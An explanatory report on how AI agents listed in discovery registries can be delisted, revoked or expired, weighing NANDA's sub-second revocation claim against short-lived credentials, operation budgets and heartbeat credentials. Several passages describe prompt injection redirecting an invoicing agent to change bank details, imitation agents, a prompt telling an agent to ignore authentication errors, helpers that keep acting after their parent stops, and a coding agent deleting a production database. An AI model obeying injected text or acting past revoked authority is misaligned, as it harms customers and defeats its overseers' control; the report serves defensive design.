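# Revoking, expiring and delisting AI agents in discovery registries

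## What it takes to cut off a listed agent

A discovery registry, or index, is a directory of AI agents. It maps an agent's name to the address where other software can reach the agent, and to the place where that software can check its credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, defines agents roughly as programs that use a language model to act on outside systems. Registries let agents from different companies find each other without an engineer connecting each pair. No design has become standard yet. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, compared fifteen mechanisms and found none that covers every situation in which agents need to find each other.

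What it takes to cut off a listed agent that goes wrong depends on what the agent already holds when the trouble starts. In an invented example used throughout, a supplier lists its invoicing agent in a public index. Customers have given the agent access tokens for their accounting systems so it can file invoices there and check which ones they have paid. It makes 10 requests a second across all those systems, or 600 a minute and 36,000 an hour, and one morning the requests start to look wrong.

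### One lookup, from name to connection

The lookup that connects a new customer to an agent shows what there is to cut off. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025) describes this lookup for an index named NANDA. The customer's purchasing software sends the agent's name to the index, which returns a record of at most 120 bytes. The record contains the agent's identifier, one or more web addresses for fuller information, and a time to live (TTL), which is how long anyone may keep using a copy before fetching a fresh one. The software follows one of those addresses to a metadata document, which NANDA calls AgentFacts. This document lists what the agent can do, who has certified it, and the network addresses, or endpoints, where it accepts requests. The software then connects to one of these endpoints.

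A client that already knows the supplier's domain can skip the index. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a widely supported protocol for delegating work between agents, the metadata document is an Agent Card at a fixed path on the agent's own domain. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), anyone may fetch and cache the card, but the endpoint requires authentication.

The purchasing software must now decide whether to trust what it has fetched. Public-key signatures help with this. A signer generates two linked numbers, a secret private key and a public key to share. The signer's software combines the private key with a document to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that document. If even one character has changed, the check fails. In NANDA, the index signs the index record, and credential issuers sign the metadata document.

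A public key is only a number, so somebody has to tie it to a name. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry in which a registration authority checks who the applicant is, and a certificate authority then signs a certificate that ties the key to the agent. The certificate authority is the issuer and can normally revoke the certificate. The customer is the relying party, which decides whether to accept it. The customer's software checks that the certificate leads back to an authority the customer trusts and that nobody has revoked it.

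The access token comes last. Once the customer is satisfied, its authorization server issues the agent a token, usually following the OAuth standard. The token is a string that the accounting system accepts as proof of permission to do certain things, such as filing invoices but not changing bank details. Anyone who presents an ordinary bearer token gets the access it grants. Because the customer issues the token, the customer can revoke it without asking the supplier or the index.

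None of these checks establishes that the agent behaves well. In the second part of the same guide, Ghumare stresses that a valid signature proves nobody altered the card, but the client must still decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether an authenticated caller may take a particular action.

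### Five things to withdraw

Someone who wants to cut off the invoicing agent can remove its listing, revoke a credential, revoke its signing key, withdraw a permission delegated to it, or stop the running process. These are separate actions, and different parties often control them.

**The listing.** Delisting removes or flags the agent's entry, so new customers stop finding it through that index. It does not stop the 10 requests a second, because the invoicing agent sends them without consulting the index. According to Raskar and colleagues, two agents need the index for their first handshake and can then do without it until their session's TTL runs out. Huang and colleagues therefore pair removing an entry with a separate mechanism for invalidating the certificate.

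Even new customers may still find a delisted agent for a while. The MCP Registry is a public catalogue of tool servers for the Model Context Protocol. Under its *moderation policy*, moderators set a removed server's status to "deleted" but leave its metadata available, and aggregators may then drop the server from their own indexes. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes how client applications poll the registry, keep a local copy and serve users from it. An index has no control over cards hosted on an agent's own domain, and Jimenez and colleagues note that publishing at a fixed address offers no way to notify clients that have already found the agent.

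If the certificate authority revokes an agent's certificate, relying parties that check its status will refuse the agent the next time it tries to prove its identity. If one customer revokes the agent's token, the agent loses access to that customer's accounting system but can still use the other customers' systems. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can survive even a successful token revocation: other credentials derived from the token, cached decisions to allow access, and work that a service has already accepted.

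*OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for agents across the internet, distinguishes suspension from revocation because a suspension can end without anyone issuing a new credential, while revocation is permanent. Under this proposal, policy determines whether a revoked agent may get a new credential.

Withdrawing a **signing key** has wider effects, because relying parties then have to doubt everything that depends on it, including honest documents. It is also easy to do incompletely. AG2, a framework for building agents, lets a server publish signatures from both an old and a new key during a changeover, according to its *card signing* documentation. A card passes if at least one signature validates, so clients that trust either key keep working. This is convenient for planned maintenance, but after a theft, the old key still works until clients stop trusting it, even if the server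 has published a new one. Systems that accept bearer tokens also don't normally check the agent's signing key, so the invoicing agent's existing tokens would keep working.

**A delegated permission.** An agent that receives authority through a token can pass that authority on to other agents. For example, an invoicing agent might give currency conversion to a smaller agent that also works for the supplier's payroll agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal control architecture in which revoking one authority invalidates every credential derived from it, so each sub-agent below loses its authority without a separate instruction. Applied to a shared agent, this could stop payroll too. Under the narrower approach in *VERA* (2026), the revocation should name the one delegation withdrawn, and an agent with another valid line of authority must stay active.

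Zhu and Wang accept the objection to cutting whole branches, but they warn that if the shared agent simply stays up, work begun under the withdrawn permission can finish under the surviving one. Their protocol therefore lets work continue only after an explicit switch to a source of authority that excludes the withdrawn one. This seems right, though it requires someone to have recorded which authority each job was running on.

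**The running process.** Switching off the program prevents new actions but does not recall those already sent. In Zhu and Wang's counterexample, a controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it, and sees the local process exit. All three observations are accurate, but a remote queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker processing that message can still turn a reservation into a completed transaction. For the invoicing agent, that could be a payment run it had scheduled for the evening. Zhu and Wang point out that A2A's cancel operation specifies only an attempt to cancel and does not guarantee that the underlying work has stopped.

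### Malicious, hijacked or copied

How much each withdrawal is worth depends on what went wrong.

An agent may be malicious from the start. Someone might list an imitation of the supplier's agent, with a card that mimics the trusted one and changes only the endpoint address. Ghumare describes this trick, which Palo Alto Networks named shadowing. Replacing the imitation's keys and tokens achieves nothing, because they already work as their owner intends, and there is no point asking the operator to switch it off. Delisting helps because this kind of fraud needs new victims, but customers who have already connected must revoke their own tokens. The operator may also come back under another name. The MCP Registry includes repeat submissions of one server under different names among its examples of spam.

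In a hijack, the operator is honest and the keys are safe, but something the agent read has redirected it. For example, a remittance note might contain a line telling it to change the bank details on every open invoice. This is prompt injection, which Surapani and colleagues classify as a way around authorization, because the agent follows text from an untrusted source using authority that a human delegated for another purpose. Its signatures and tokens are all still valid. Changing the keys is useless, because the agent would read the same note again. The supplier needs to stop the process, suspend the misused permissions and remove the poisoned text, and will then want to return the agent to service. Metadata documents can also carry such text to other systems, since clients often feed a card's descriptions and example prompts to their own language model.

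Someone who has copied an agent's token or private signing key can keep sending requests from a machine unknown to the supplier, even after the supplier switches the agent off. Delisting does little to stop a thief who already knows where the customers' systems are. Only the parties that accept the copied secret can block it. If a token was copied, the customer revokes it and issues another, and the agent can keep its signing key. A copied signing key is worse because the thief can sign new documents in the agent's name.

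In the first minutes of an incident, a customer often can't tell a hijacked agent from a thief using its token, because both can send identical requests. This favours a reversible first step, such as suspending the token at the customer's own gateway, which protects that customer in either case.

### From first misuse to last effect

Cutting off a listed agent takes five stages. First, someone detects the misuse. Someone with the power to act then decides to cut the agent off, and the issuer or registry publishes the withdrawal. Next, notice of the withdrawal reaches the systems that need it. Finally, each enforcement point (a gateway or service that allows or refuses the agent's requests) starts refusing them. An enforcement point that still allows requests after the withdrawal is honouring stale authority, which is permission that has already been revoked.

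The later stages are easy to confuse. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides them into six checkpoints, two for each stage. For publication, the issuer records the revocation and queues a notice. For propagation, a receiver acknowledges the notice and stores it. For enforcement, every gateway installs the refusal, and no further effect gets through during a set observation period. Systems may report a revocation as complete well before they reach enforcement.

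Their experiment had eight gateways, four behind each of two receivers. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the researchers blocked one of them from passing it on. In each of 30 rounds, that receiver's four gateways let through all 112 of the calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. The researchers had fixed that split in advance, so the figure does not estimate how often such failures happen in practice. Their accompanying argument, which does not depend on the count, is that nobody can tell from records that stop at storage whether every gateway refuses the agent. The records could be identical if one gateway never received the revocation.

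In *OpenAgenet*, a status change may pass through more hops than that: governance events on a blockchain, a central platform, a separate indexing service and the caches of individual nodes. The design therefore calls for every verification result to include the status's source and the time it was observed. Delay also has legal consequences. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that at common law, revoking an agent's actual authority does not by itself release the principal. A supplier that has held its agent out as authorised remains bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation.

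In a hypothetical case, the invoicing agent makes 10 requests a second. Its customers take 20 minutes to notice the misuse and another 10 to agree on revoking its tokens. Publishing the revocation takes one second. The customers' gateways recheck tokens every five minutes, so some may accept revoked tokens for up to five minutes after publication. The agent therefore makes 12,000 requests before detection, 6,000 while people decide, 10 during publication and up to 3,000 during propagation. A vendor could truthfully advertise one-second revocation, even though that second accounts for only 10 of about 21,000 requests.

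Raskar and colleagues promise revocation in under a second for NANDA, while the sample index record in their paper has a TTL of one hour. Both figures can be true because the first applies to a credential's status and the second to how long an address may be cached.

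## The case for an index with sub-second revocation

Project NANDA, an open research effort that started at MIT, promises sub-second revocation. Its researchers argue that agents need a new index partly because the web's existing ways of withdrawing trust are too slow and too coarse. This criticism is mostly fair, but whether NANDA would do better depends on how often the parties relying on an agent check its status, which the project has not settled.

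### Why DNS and web certificates look too slow

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a website's name into a network address, and a certificate shows that the server at that address controls the name. *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) argues that both were designed for human timescales. Large providers pick up a changed DNS record within seconds, but some consumer internet providers keep old copies, so a change can take 24 to 48 hours to reach everyone. Automation has cut the time to issue a certificate to under a minute, but a revocation still takes minutes to spread. If trillions of agents held certificates, the lists of revoked certificates would become unmanageable.

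AI Engineer's *The Agentic Web* (2026), a write-up of a talk by two NANDA contributors, describes the trillions of agents as projections that motivate the design. The case for fast revocation doesn't depend on them, because even one hijacked agent can do a lot of damage while its revocation spreads.

The argument is strongest on delegation. Companies already run thousands of short-lived cloud programs, but a person, or a script a person wrote, gives each one its credentials, and a revocation that takes a minute is usually fast enough. An agent can create helpers on its own and give them some of its privileges. Suppose the invoicing agent starts a helper to chase late payments, and the helper begins sending customers false bank details. The supplier's staff may not have known the helper existed. Raskar and colleagues therefore want such grants to be revocable instantly, and they reject access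 tokens that stay valid for minutes and certificates that caches keep for hours.

A web certificate may also be the wrong thing to revoke. It proves only that the supplier controls a domain, which remains true even when malicious instructions in a remittance note hijack the supplier's invoicing agent. If an issuer had certified something narrower, such as that the agent handles payments safely, it could withdraw that claim and leave the agent's identity intact.

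Agents also move between hosts. If an agent's name includes its hosting company's domain, the agent needs a new name when it moves, and a revocation attached to the old name does not carry over to the new one. Raskar and colleagues propose an identifier that is independent of the host, so that the agent's revocation status can still apply after it moves.

All this makes a good case for faster and narrower revocation, but a weaker one for a new index, because *Upgrade or Switch* also describes how the existing web could be improved. DNS servers could send changes to subscribers instead of waiting for them to ask, with a target of under one second worldwide. A web server could attach a statement from its certificate authority that its certificate is still good, with each statement valid for one minute. Raskar and colleagues estimate that the DNS and addressing upgrades would take 12 to 18 months,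 while a purpose-built network that spreads changes in milliseconds would take three to five years. They expect some mixture of the two. At 10 requests a second, one minute of stale certificate status would let the invoicing agent make up to 600 requests, which is still bad but far fewer than it could make in a day.

### Where revocation happens in NANDA's design

In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar and colleagues deliberately limit each record in NANDA's index to details that rarely change. They estimate that this cuts the number of writes about 10,000-fold compared with DNS. Details that change often go into AgentFacts, which the agent's operator can host elsewhere and update without touching the index. Revocation also happens outside the index and is up to the issuers.

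Issuers sign AgentFacts as verifiable credentials, a format from the World Wide Web Consortium for signed statements that software can check. Several issuers can vouch for different things about one agent, and each claim leads back to its issuer and to a status list, a signed file in which the issuer marks revoked credentials. Every signed object also has an expiry time. Raskar and colleagues propose credentials that last less than five minutes, and they give each layer its own TTL. The lifetimes in their text and examples vary a great deal:

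| What a client may keep | Lifetime in the index paper | What an out-of-date copy allows |
|---|---|---|
| Index record | 1 hour in the main example, 5 minutes in another | Finding an agent after its delisting |
| Short-lived credential | Under 5 minutes | Accepting a claim that the issuer has withdrawn |
| Static endpoint | 1 to 6 hours | Connecting to an address no longer in use |
| Rotating endpoint | 5 to 15 minutes | The same, for less time |
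| Adaptive routing token | 30 to 60 seconds | The same, for about a minute |
| Sample certification in the appendix | 1 year | Relying on an old certification, if nobody checks its status |

Suppose an auditor has certified the invoicing agent to handle payments, and the customers' gateways require that certification. On the morning of the hijack, the auditor marks the certification as revoked in its status list. If every gateway reads the current list before allowing a request, the agent's next request fails, quite possibly within a second.

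The hard part of sub-second revocation is getting every gateway to check an agent's status; the network is fast enough. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) reports that lookups in a prototype of a different registry, called ATI, took 25 milliseconds on average, and 99 in 100 finished within 165 milliseconds. These timings don't show how long a withdrawal takes to reach everyone, but a status check of similar speed would finish well within a second.

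### The sub-second claim against the paper's own figures

Short-lived credentials alone do not stop an agent within a second of revocation, although Raskar and colleagues write in the index paper that credentials lasting under five minutes "allow sub-second revocation". If the auditor issues a five-minute credential at 9:00:00 and revokes it one second later, gateways that check only the signature and the expiry time will accept it until 9:05:00. In those 299 seconds the invoicing agent can make 2,990 requests. If revocations came at random moments, agents could keep using their credentials for an average of two and a half minutes. By this measure NANDA would be slower than the upgraded web in *Upgrade or Switch*, which has one-minute certificate statements.

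For a revocation to take effect in under a second, either every relying party must check the credential's status at least once a second or before each request, or the issuer must push the revocation to all of them. Each check must also read the issuer's current list, because a copy held by an intermediary may be minutes old.

Raskar and colleagues describe a system in which clients fetch revocation lists from issuers "during interaction", which could mean once at the start of a session or before every request. The difference matters a great deal for an agent that keeps a session open all day. The paper also counts offline verification among the advantages of signed credentials, but a customer who is offline can confirm who signed a credential and cannot learn that the issuer revoked it ten seconds ago.

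Pushing raises a different problem because the issuer must know whom to tell. NANDA lets clients fetch AgentFacts privately through a third-party host, so that the agent's operator does not learn who is looking. An issuer with no record of who uses its credential can't notify them. Clients could subscribe to updates, but they would then reveal to the issuer which agents they deal with. Singh and colleagues, whose comparison of registries shares several authors with the index paper, mention "revocation events" for AgentFacts but do not explain who would receive them.

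Clients can also reach an agent through the index without checking its credentials. In Raskar and colleagues' design, a client that needs little metadata can go straight from the index record to an endpoint. With adaptive routing, where a separate service picks the endpoint, fetching AgentFacts is optional unless the client's policy requires it. A client that skips AgentFacts won't see there that a claim has been revoked, however quickly the issuer publishes the revocation, so it would need to check the agent's status some other way before connecting.

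The longer TTLs matter most for delisting. Suppose a customer's software fetches the invoicing agent's index record just before the index removes it. The software can use its copy for an hour. If it follows the record to the AgentFacts document at the end of that hour, and the document is still online, it can get a static endpoint and keep it for another six hours. Unless it checks the agent's credentials in the meantime, it could still be connecting to the delisted agent almost seven hours after the removal. A cached copy of AgentFacts could lengthen the delay further, but the paper gives no typical TTL for that document.

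In the appendix, a sample translation agent holds a "verified" certification dated 15 March 2025 that expires on 15 March 2026. Raskar and colleagues do not explain how this one-year lifetime fits with five-minute credentials. The issuer might wrap the certification in a short-lived credential and keep renewing that credential, in which case it could cut the agent off within five minutes by refusing to renew. The sample document also has no TTL and no address for a status list, although the credential around it could carry one. Someone who implemented the sample as printed could end up trusting a withdrawn certification for months.

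The index paper lists sub-second revocation as one of five "concrete guarantees" but reports no measured revocation time. It leaves the formal revocation protocols and dispute resolution procedure to future work. It also leaves open whether agents, registries, credential authorities or outside policy services should set TTLs. This is a large gap because a revocation can take as long as the longest period for which someone may trust an old answer. A malicious agent that could set its own TTLs would have a strong incentive to choose long ones.

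### The best reply, and what it costs

The best defence of the design is that an old address does no harm if the credential is fresh. A customer that checks an agent's status each time can keep its endpoint for six hours and still refuse to deal with it one second after a revocation. On this view, the long TTLs in the table do not matter, and clients that skip the check are misusing the system. Raskar and colleagues require clients to verify signatures and freshness. They also advise clients to set cache lifetimes shorter than the TTL of the weakest credential involved, and to consult several sources about high-risk agents, such as those in finance or healthcare.

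Keeping cache lifetimes shorter than the shortest credential lifetime is sensible, because it stops caches from delaying revocation longer than the credential's own expiry would. But it doesn't get revocation below a second. If the shortest-lived credential lasts five minutes, a client can follow the rule and still reuse a "not revoked" answer for 4 minutes and 59 seconds.

The rule also requires more work than it might seem to. If it applied to every cached item, clients would have to refresh an index record cached for an hour at least 12 times as often, and an endpoint cached for six hours at least 72 times as often. The small records would still save the index most of its writes, but much of the benefit of caching would be lost. If each of a trillion agents renewed a single credential every five minutes, issuers would also have to produce more than three billion signatures a second together.

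Sub-second revocation would add still more load. A gateway that reads a status list every second makes 86,400 fetches a day, 300 times as many as one that reads it every five minutes. If the gateway instead checks before each request, the number of checks grows with traffic. The ATI prototype handled more than 29,000 lookups a second, and a status service with that capacity could cover about 2,900 agents as busy as the invoicing agent. Copies of the lists on servers close to the clients would spread the load, and Raskar and colleagues recommend caching AgentFacts that way to speed up lookups. However, each added layer of copies can return an outdated status after an agent is revoked.

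Every check also delays the agent. In *Upgrade or Switch*, Raskar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured whether agents need to find and authenticate each other in 5, 50 or 500 milliseconds, and that every extra round trip adds delay as well as safety. A customer could reasonably insist on a fresh check before the invoicing agent changes bank details, but accept a minute-old answer when the agent asks whether an invoice has been paid. The index paper allows TTLs to vary with how critical an agent is. This compromise would vary them by action and give up sub-second revocation for most of what the agent does.

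### What NANDA has published since

The follow-up papers from August 2025 don't include the missing measurement. Singh and colleagues repeat the claim that NANDA revokes credentials in under a second and contrast this with A2A, where the delay depends on how often a client refetches the Agent Card. This contrast overstates NANDA's advantage, since NANDA's delay depends on how often a client refetches the status list. Singh and colleagues also announce plans to establish the index at MIT and host it at 15 universities.

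Wang, Raskar and colleagues (2025) apply the design to large companies in *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice*. They include status lists among NANDA's dependencies, so somebody has to build and run those lists. They also want administrators to be able to pause or terminate an agent in real time, which would help against a hijack but not against a copied token.

*NANDA Adaptive Resolver* (Zinky, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that chooses an endpoint for each request, based on circumstances such as the client's location and the load on the system. It does this mainly to keep connections fast and reliable, but it could also stop giving out a revoked agent's address. New connections through the server would then fail almost at once. This would not affect requests that the agent itself sends, or clients that already have a fixed address, which Zinky and colleagues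 permit as a shortcut.

*Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors* (Raskar, Sharaf and Chari, 2026), a July draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives the most careful treatment of revocation. It is also the most modest. It leaves DNS in place wherever DNS already works, and its index serves those who can't easily publish that way, such as a small bakery with managed web hosting or a person who has only an email address. This is a more limited case than the argument that agents have outgrown the web's foundations.

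The draft rightly requires that a revoked or compromised target not remain usable merely because a cached copy has not expired. To comply, a client must check for revocation before each use or receive a notice, but the draft defines no notices and sets no time limit. It also makes both the expiry date and the address for checking revocation optional. In its examples, a bakery's ordering agent has a revocation address but no expiry date. A man's personal agent has no revocation address, only proof of his email account that expires three months after the draft's date. If he revoked the agent's record the next day, a client with a cached copy would have to know to ask the registry again.

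Revocation in the draft also covers less than a credential. It withdraws the link between a name and an Agent Card, which is closer to delisting, and the invoicing agent's access tokens would remain valid. Raskar and colleagues state explicitly that finding an agent does not authorise anything.

The software fits the same division of labour, in which issuers do the revoking. Nexartis' *NANDA Index*, a copy of the project's index code on GitHub, documents commands for deleting an agent and changing its status, but none for revoking a credential, so running the index does not by itself provide fast revocation. According to the documentation for *nanda index frontend*, a web interface for registering agents, users can modify only the agents they created, so a customer who spots an imitation of the invoicing agent could not use the interface to remove it. *A Global Switchboard for the Agentic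 Web*, a preprint about a broader version of the index, lists trust mechanisms among the parts that still need formal definition.

In the 2026 talk, the NANDA contributors describe a message box that stands in front of an agent and checks who is sending each message before passing it on. If the box looked up the sender's current status every time, it could refuse a revoked agent's next message. The project also has a simulator, NandaTown, in which developers can swap in their own identity or registry software and watch how a network of agents behaves. NandaTown could test whether every simulated agent refuses a revoked one, but it can't yet test the sub-second claim because, as AI Engineer notes, messages in its default setup arrive with no delay. Testing that claim would require revoking a credential on a real network and recording when the last relying party stopped accepting it.

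## The case for credentials that expire quickly

An issuer that can't count on everyone to check for revocations can instead issue short-lived credentials and stop renewing them when an agent goes wrong. NANDA's five-minute credentials borrow this idea from older systems. Supporters consider refusing to renew the most dependable form of revocation because it needs so little cooperation. It works even at a gateway that has never fetched a status list, because software that checks a credential's signature normally checks its expiry time too. The issuer still needs its own list of agents to refuse, but nobody else has to read it.

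### Web certificates are getting shorter

The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules for web certificates, has largely accepted this argument. In April 2025 it voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 certificate authorities and all four participating browser makers in favour, five authorities abstaining and nobody against. According to DigiCert, a certificate authority, the limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

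One of the ballot's arguments for shorter lifetimes is that certificates go stale. A certificate records what was true on the day it was issued, and the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the domain has changed hands or someone else has obtained the key. Revocation is supposed to deal with this, but it needs several parties to act, and the ballot concedes that authorities do not consistently revoke on time, even when the rules set a deadline. Browsers may then fail to reach the status service or give up waiting for it. The ballot describes expiry dates, by contrast, as "incredibly reliable".

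Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, now offers certificates that last 160 hours, which is just under a week and far shorter than the new limit requires (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). McPherrin calls revocation unreliable and notes that after a key theft, many relying parties stay exposed until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days. The short certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, although its default lifetime will drop from 90 days to 45 over the next few years. The common rules, CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, now define "short-lived" as seven days or less, and a certificate's lifetime helps determine whether it must point to a revocation list.

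The web's experience applies only partly to agents. The rules cover certificates for servers on the public internet, such as the one at an agent's endpoint, but not the access tokens that the invoicing agent presents to its customers. Status checks are also harder on the web because billions of browsers would have to query services they have no relationship with. A customer's gateway that deals with a few dozen agents could check each one much more easily. Even a six-day lifetime is far too long for a credential used by software that makes 10 requests a second.

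### Software identities that last an hour or less

Companies already give much shorter-lived credentials to their own programs. *SPIFFE* is a standard for identifying running programs, or workloads, and SPIRE is software that issues the identities. SPIRE's certificates last one hour by default, according to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*. SPIRE checks a workload and its environment, issues a key and certificate if the workload passes, and repeats the process automatically before they expire. SPIFFE identities also come as signed tokens, which last five minutes by default, according to SecureW2's *Workload Identity*.

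This practice matters here because standards bodies have mostly chosen to treat agents as workloads rather than users, according to the survey *AI Identity* (2026). The survey also cites an industry group on non-human identities, which argues that such credentials need an authoritative registry and that each needs a named owner. That seems right for refusals to renew, since automatic renewal will otherwise continue until somebody takes responsibility for stopping it. Surapani and colleagues favour separating a stable record of who the agent is from short-lived, narrow permissions for what it may do. Withdrawing a permission then leaves the record intact for auditors.

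OAuth access tokens usually last somewhat longer, from 15 to 60 minutes according to *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026). If the invoicing agent holds such a token, a customer can withdraw its access by telling the authorization server not to issue another.

### Requests per second multiplied by lifetime

A token's lifetime limits how many requests an agent can make after the issuer decides to stop renewing it. If a token lasts *T* seconds and the issuer makes that decision *t* seconds after signing it, gateways will accept the token for another *T* − *t* seconds. An agent that makes *r* requests a second can therefore make *r* × (*T* − *t*) more requests. The upper bound is *r* × *T*, which the agent approaches if the issuer decides just after signing the token.

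At 10 requests a second, the invoicing agent could make up to 36,000 requests after the decision if its token lasts an hour, 3,000 if it lasts five minutes, and 600 if it lasts one minute. If customers accepted a 160-hour certificate as its only credential, it could make up to 5.76 million.

The average is lower than the bound but more than half of it, because in practice agents renew early so that a brief fault doesn't lock them out. If they renewed only at the last moment, the average would be half the bound. The documentation for hoop.dev, an access gateway, recommends a five-minute token that the agent replaces about every two and a half minutes. The newest token then has at least half its life left, and three quarters on average. For the invoicing agent, that means an average of 2,250 requests after the decision rather than 1,500.

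A bigger weakness is that the formula depends on a rate the attacker can choose. A thief who copies a five-minute token and sends 1,000 requests a second gets up to 300,000 of them accepted. The customer can restore the lower bound with a rate limit at the gateway. It could also drop time from the formula and count requests instead.

### Parakhin's simulation of four strategies

South considered expiry times ill-suited to fast agents and suggested credentials that allow a fixed number of operations. Parakhin (2026) formalized this in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* and compared it with three alternatives. The idea comes from computer chips, where several processors keep private copies of the same data and must detect when a copy is out of date. A token is similarly a copy of a permission, and it goes out of date when the permission is revoked.

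Parakhin's simulator advances in abstract steps called ticks. The four strategies are:

- **Expiry.** The agent can use its credential until a fixed TTL runs out.
- **Check on use.** The system checks the credential's status at set intervals.
- **Immediate invalidation.** The authority tells every holder as soon as it revokes, but the message takes time to arrive.
- **Operation budget.** The credential allows a fixed number of operations, after which the agent must ask the authority for another.

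Each strategy ran ten times in each of three scenarios, for 120 runs in all. The ten runs used different seeds, the starting numbers from which a program generates its random choices. In the scenario that best shows the effect of speed, one agent synchronises sales records at 100 operations per tick, and the authority revokes its credential at the start. The TTL is 60 ticks, the checks come every 23 ticks, an invalidation message takes five ticks and the budget is 50 operations.

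| Average unauthorised operations | Fast sales agent | Banking agents | Misbehaving agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Check on use | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| Immediate invalidation | 500 | 14.9 | 108 |
| Operation budget | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

All ten runs of the sales scenario gave identical results because nothing in it was random. The results therefore confirm the arithmetic (100 × 60 = 6,000, for instance) but provide little evidence of how real systems behave. Parakhin's formula for check on use adds the network delay to the interval between checks. The scenario lists a delay of five ticks, which would give 2,800 operations, but the calculation oddly uses one tick and gives 2,400.

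The headline result, a 120-fold reduction from 6,000 operations to 50, depends as much on the settings as on the method. An agent doing 100 operations per tick uses up a budget of 50 in half a tick, so a TTL of half a tick would have achieved the same reduction. The agent also has to renew 120 times as often, once every 50 operations instead of once every 6,000 with the 60-tick TTL. Parakhin estimates the overhead at 2% of operations for a budget of 50 and 10% for a budget of 10.

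In the banking scenario, ten agents connected by up to three levels of delegation each act in about half of all ticks, and the budget does slightly worse than expiry. The timing favors expiry, because the credentials last 120 ticks and the revocation comes at tick 100, leaving only 20 ticks. But the result also shows a drawback of budgets, since a slow agent can make one last a long time. In the third scenario, five agents begin misbehaving and a monitoring system revokes their credentials automatically. The TTL is 3,000 ticks and the simulation runs for only 300, so no credential ever expires, and the 184-fold advantage that Parakhin reports for the budget over expiry is close to meaningless. Check on use beats immediate invalidation only because the next check happened to come about two ticks after the revocation, while the invalidation message took ten.

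### What an operation budget can and can't limit

A budget limits how much an agent can do after revocation, however fast it runs. If an agent has used *k* of its *n* operations when the authority revokes its credential, it has *n* − *k* left. A faster agent uses them up sooner but can't get any more, because the authority will refuse its next request for a credential. The thief sending 1,000 requests a second would get at most 50 through, the same as someone sending one a minute. Parakhin concludes that agents faster than about 10 operations a second should not hold credentials limited only by time. The invoicing agent runs at about that speed.

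Combining the two limits would work better than either alone. A credential that allows 50 operations within five minutes stops a fast thief after 50 operations and a slow one after five minutes. At its usual speed, the invoicing agent would have to renew this credential every five seconds.

But if five gateways each keep their own count, a thief can spend a budget of 50 five times over. If they share one counter, every request needs a lookup, which is close to the status check that short-lived credentials were meant to avoid. Copying the agent causes a similar problem. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe a payment agent with a budget of 100 units that produces two modified successors. If each inherits the full grant, together they can spend 200. Zhu and Wang propose a central ledger that divides the remaining budget between the successors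 and retires the original in the same step.

A budget limits how many operations an agent performs, but not how much harm each one does. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging operations within the limit, and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database. For the invoicing agent, a single request might redirect a large customer's payments to a new bank account. Customers could give routine invoice filing a budget of 50 and require fresh approval for each change of bank details, but then the approval, not the budget, would prevent the redirection. Revocation also can't undo disclosure, since an agent that has read 50 customer records still has their contents after it loses access.

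### Heartbeats from a parent agent

Deochake considers the helpers that agents create. Suppose the invoicing agent has started 50 helpers, each with a one-hour token. If the supplier shuts down the invoicing agent, the helpers can keep working until their tokens expire. Deochake calls these helpers zombie agents and proposes making their credentials depend on regular signals that the parent agent is still running.

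Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, containing the current time period. To make a request, a helper sends its credential, the latest heartbeat and its own signature over a random number supplied by the gateway. The gateway checks that the heartbeat is at most three periods old, that the parent signed it, that the credential belongs to that parent and that the helper's signature is valid. It needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can run these checks without contacting anyone. When the parent stops, the heartbeats stop, and within 40 seconds no gateway accepts the helpers. A helper making 10 requests a second could get 400 through in that time.

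In Deochake's tests of the protocol, the longest delay with these settings was 39.2 seconds. A one-hour token lasts 90 times as long, but a five-minute certificate lasts only about seven times as long. Another test used five agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the delay limited to 20 seconds. After Deochake killed the parent, agents with ordinary OAuth tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds. Their tokens were valid for almost another hour, long enough to make about 14,000 calls at that pace. Agents with heartbeat credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none.

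The protocol was also effective when a malicious prompt told an agent to ignore authentication errors and keep working. The agent tried 10 more calls, but the gateway refused them all. With only software guardrails in place, 20 such calls had succeeded. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, killing the one at the top cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. The extra checks added 0.71% to the total running time of five typical tasks.

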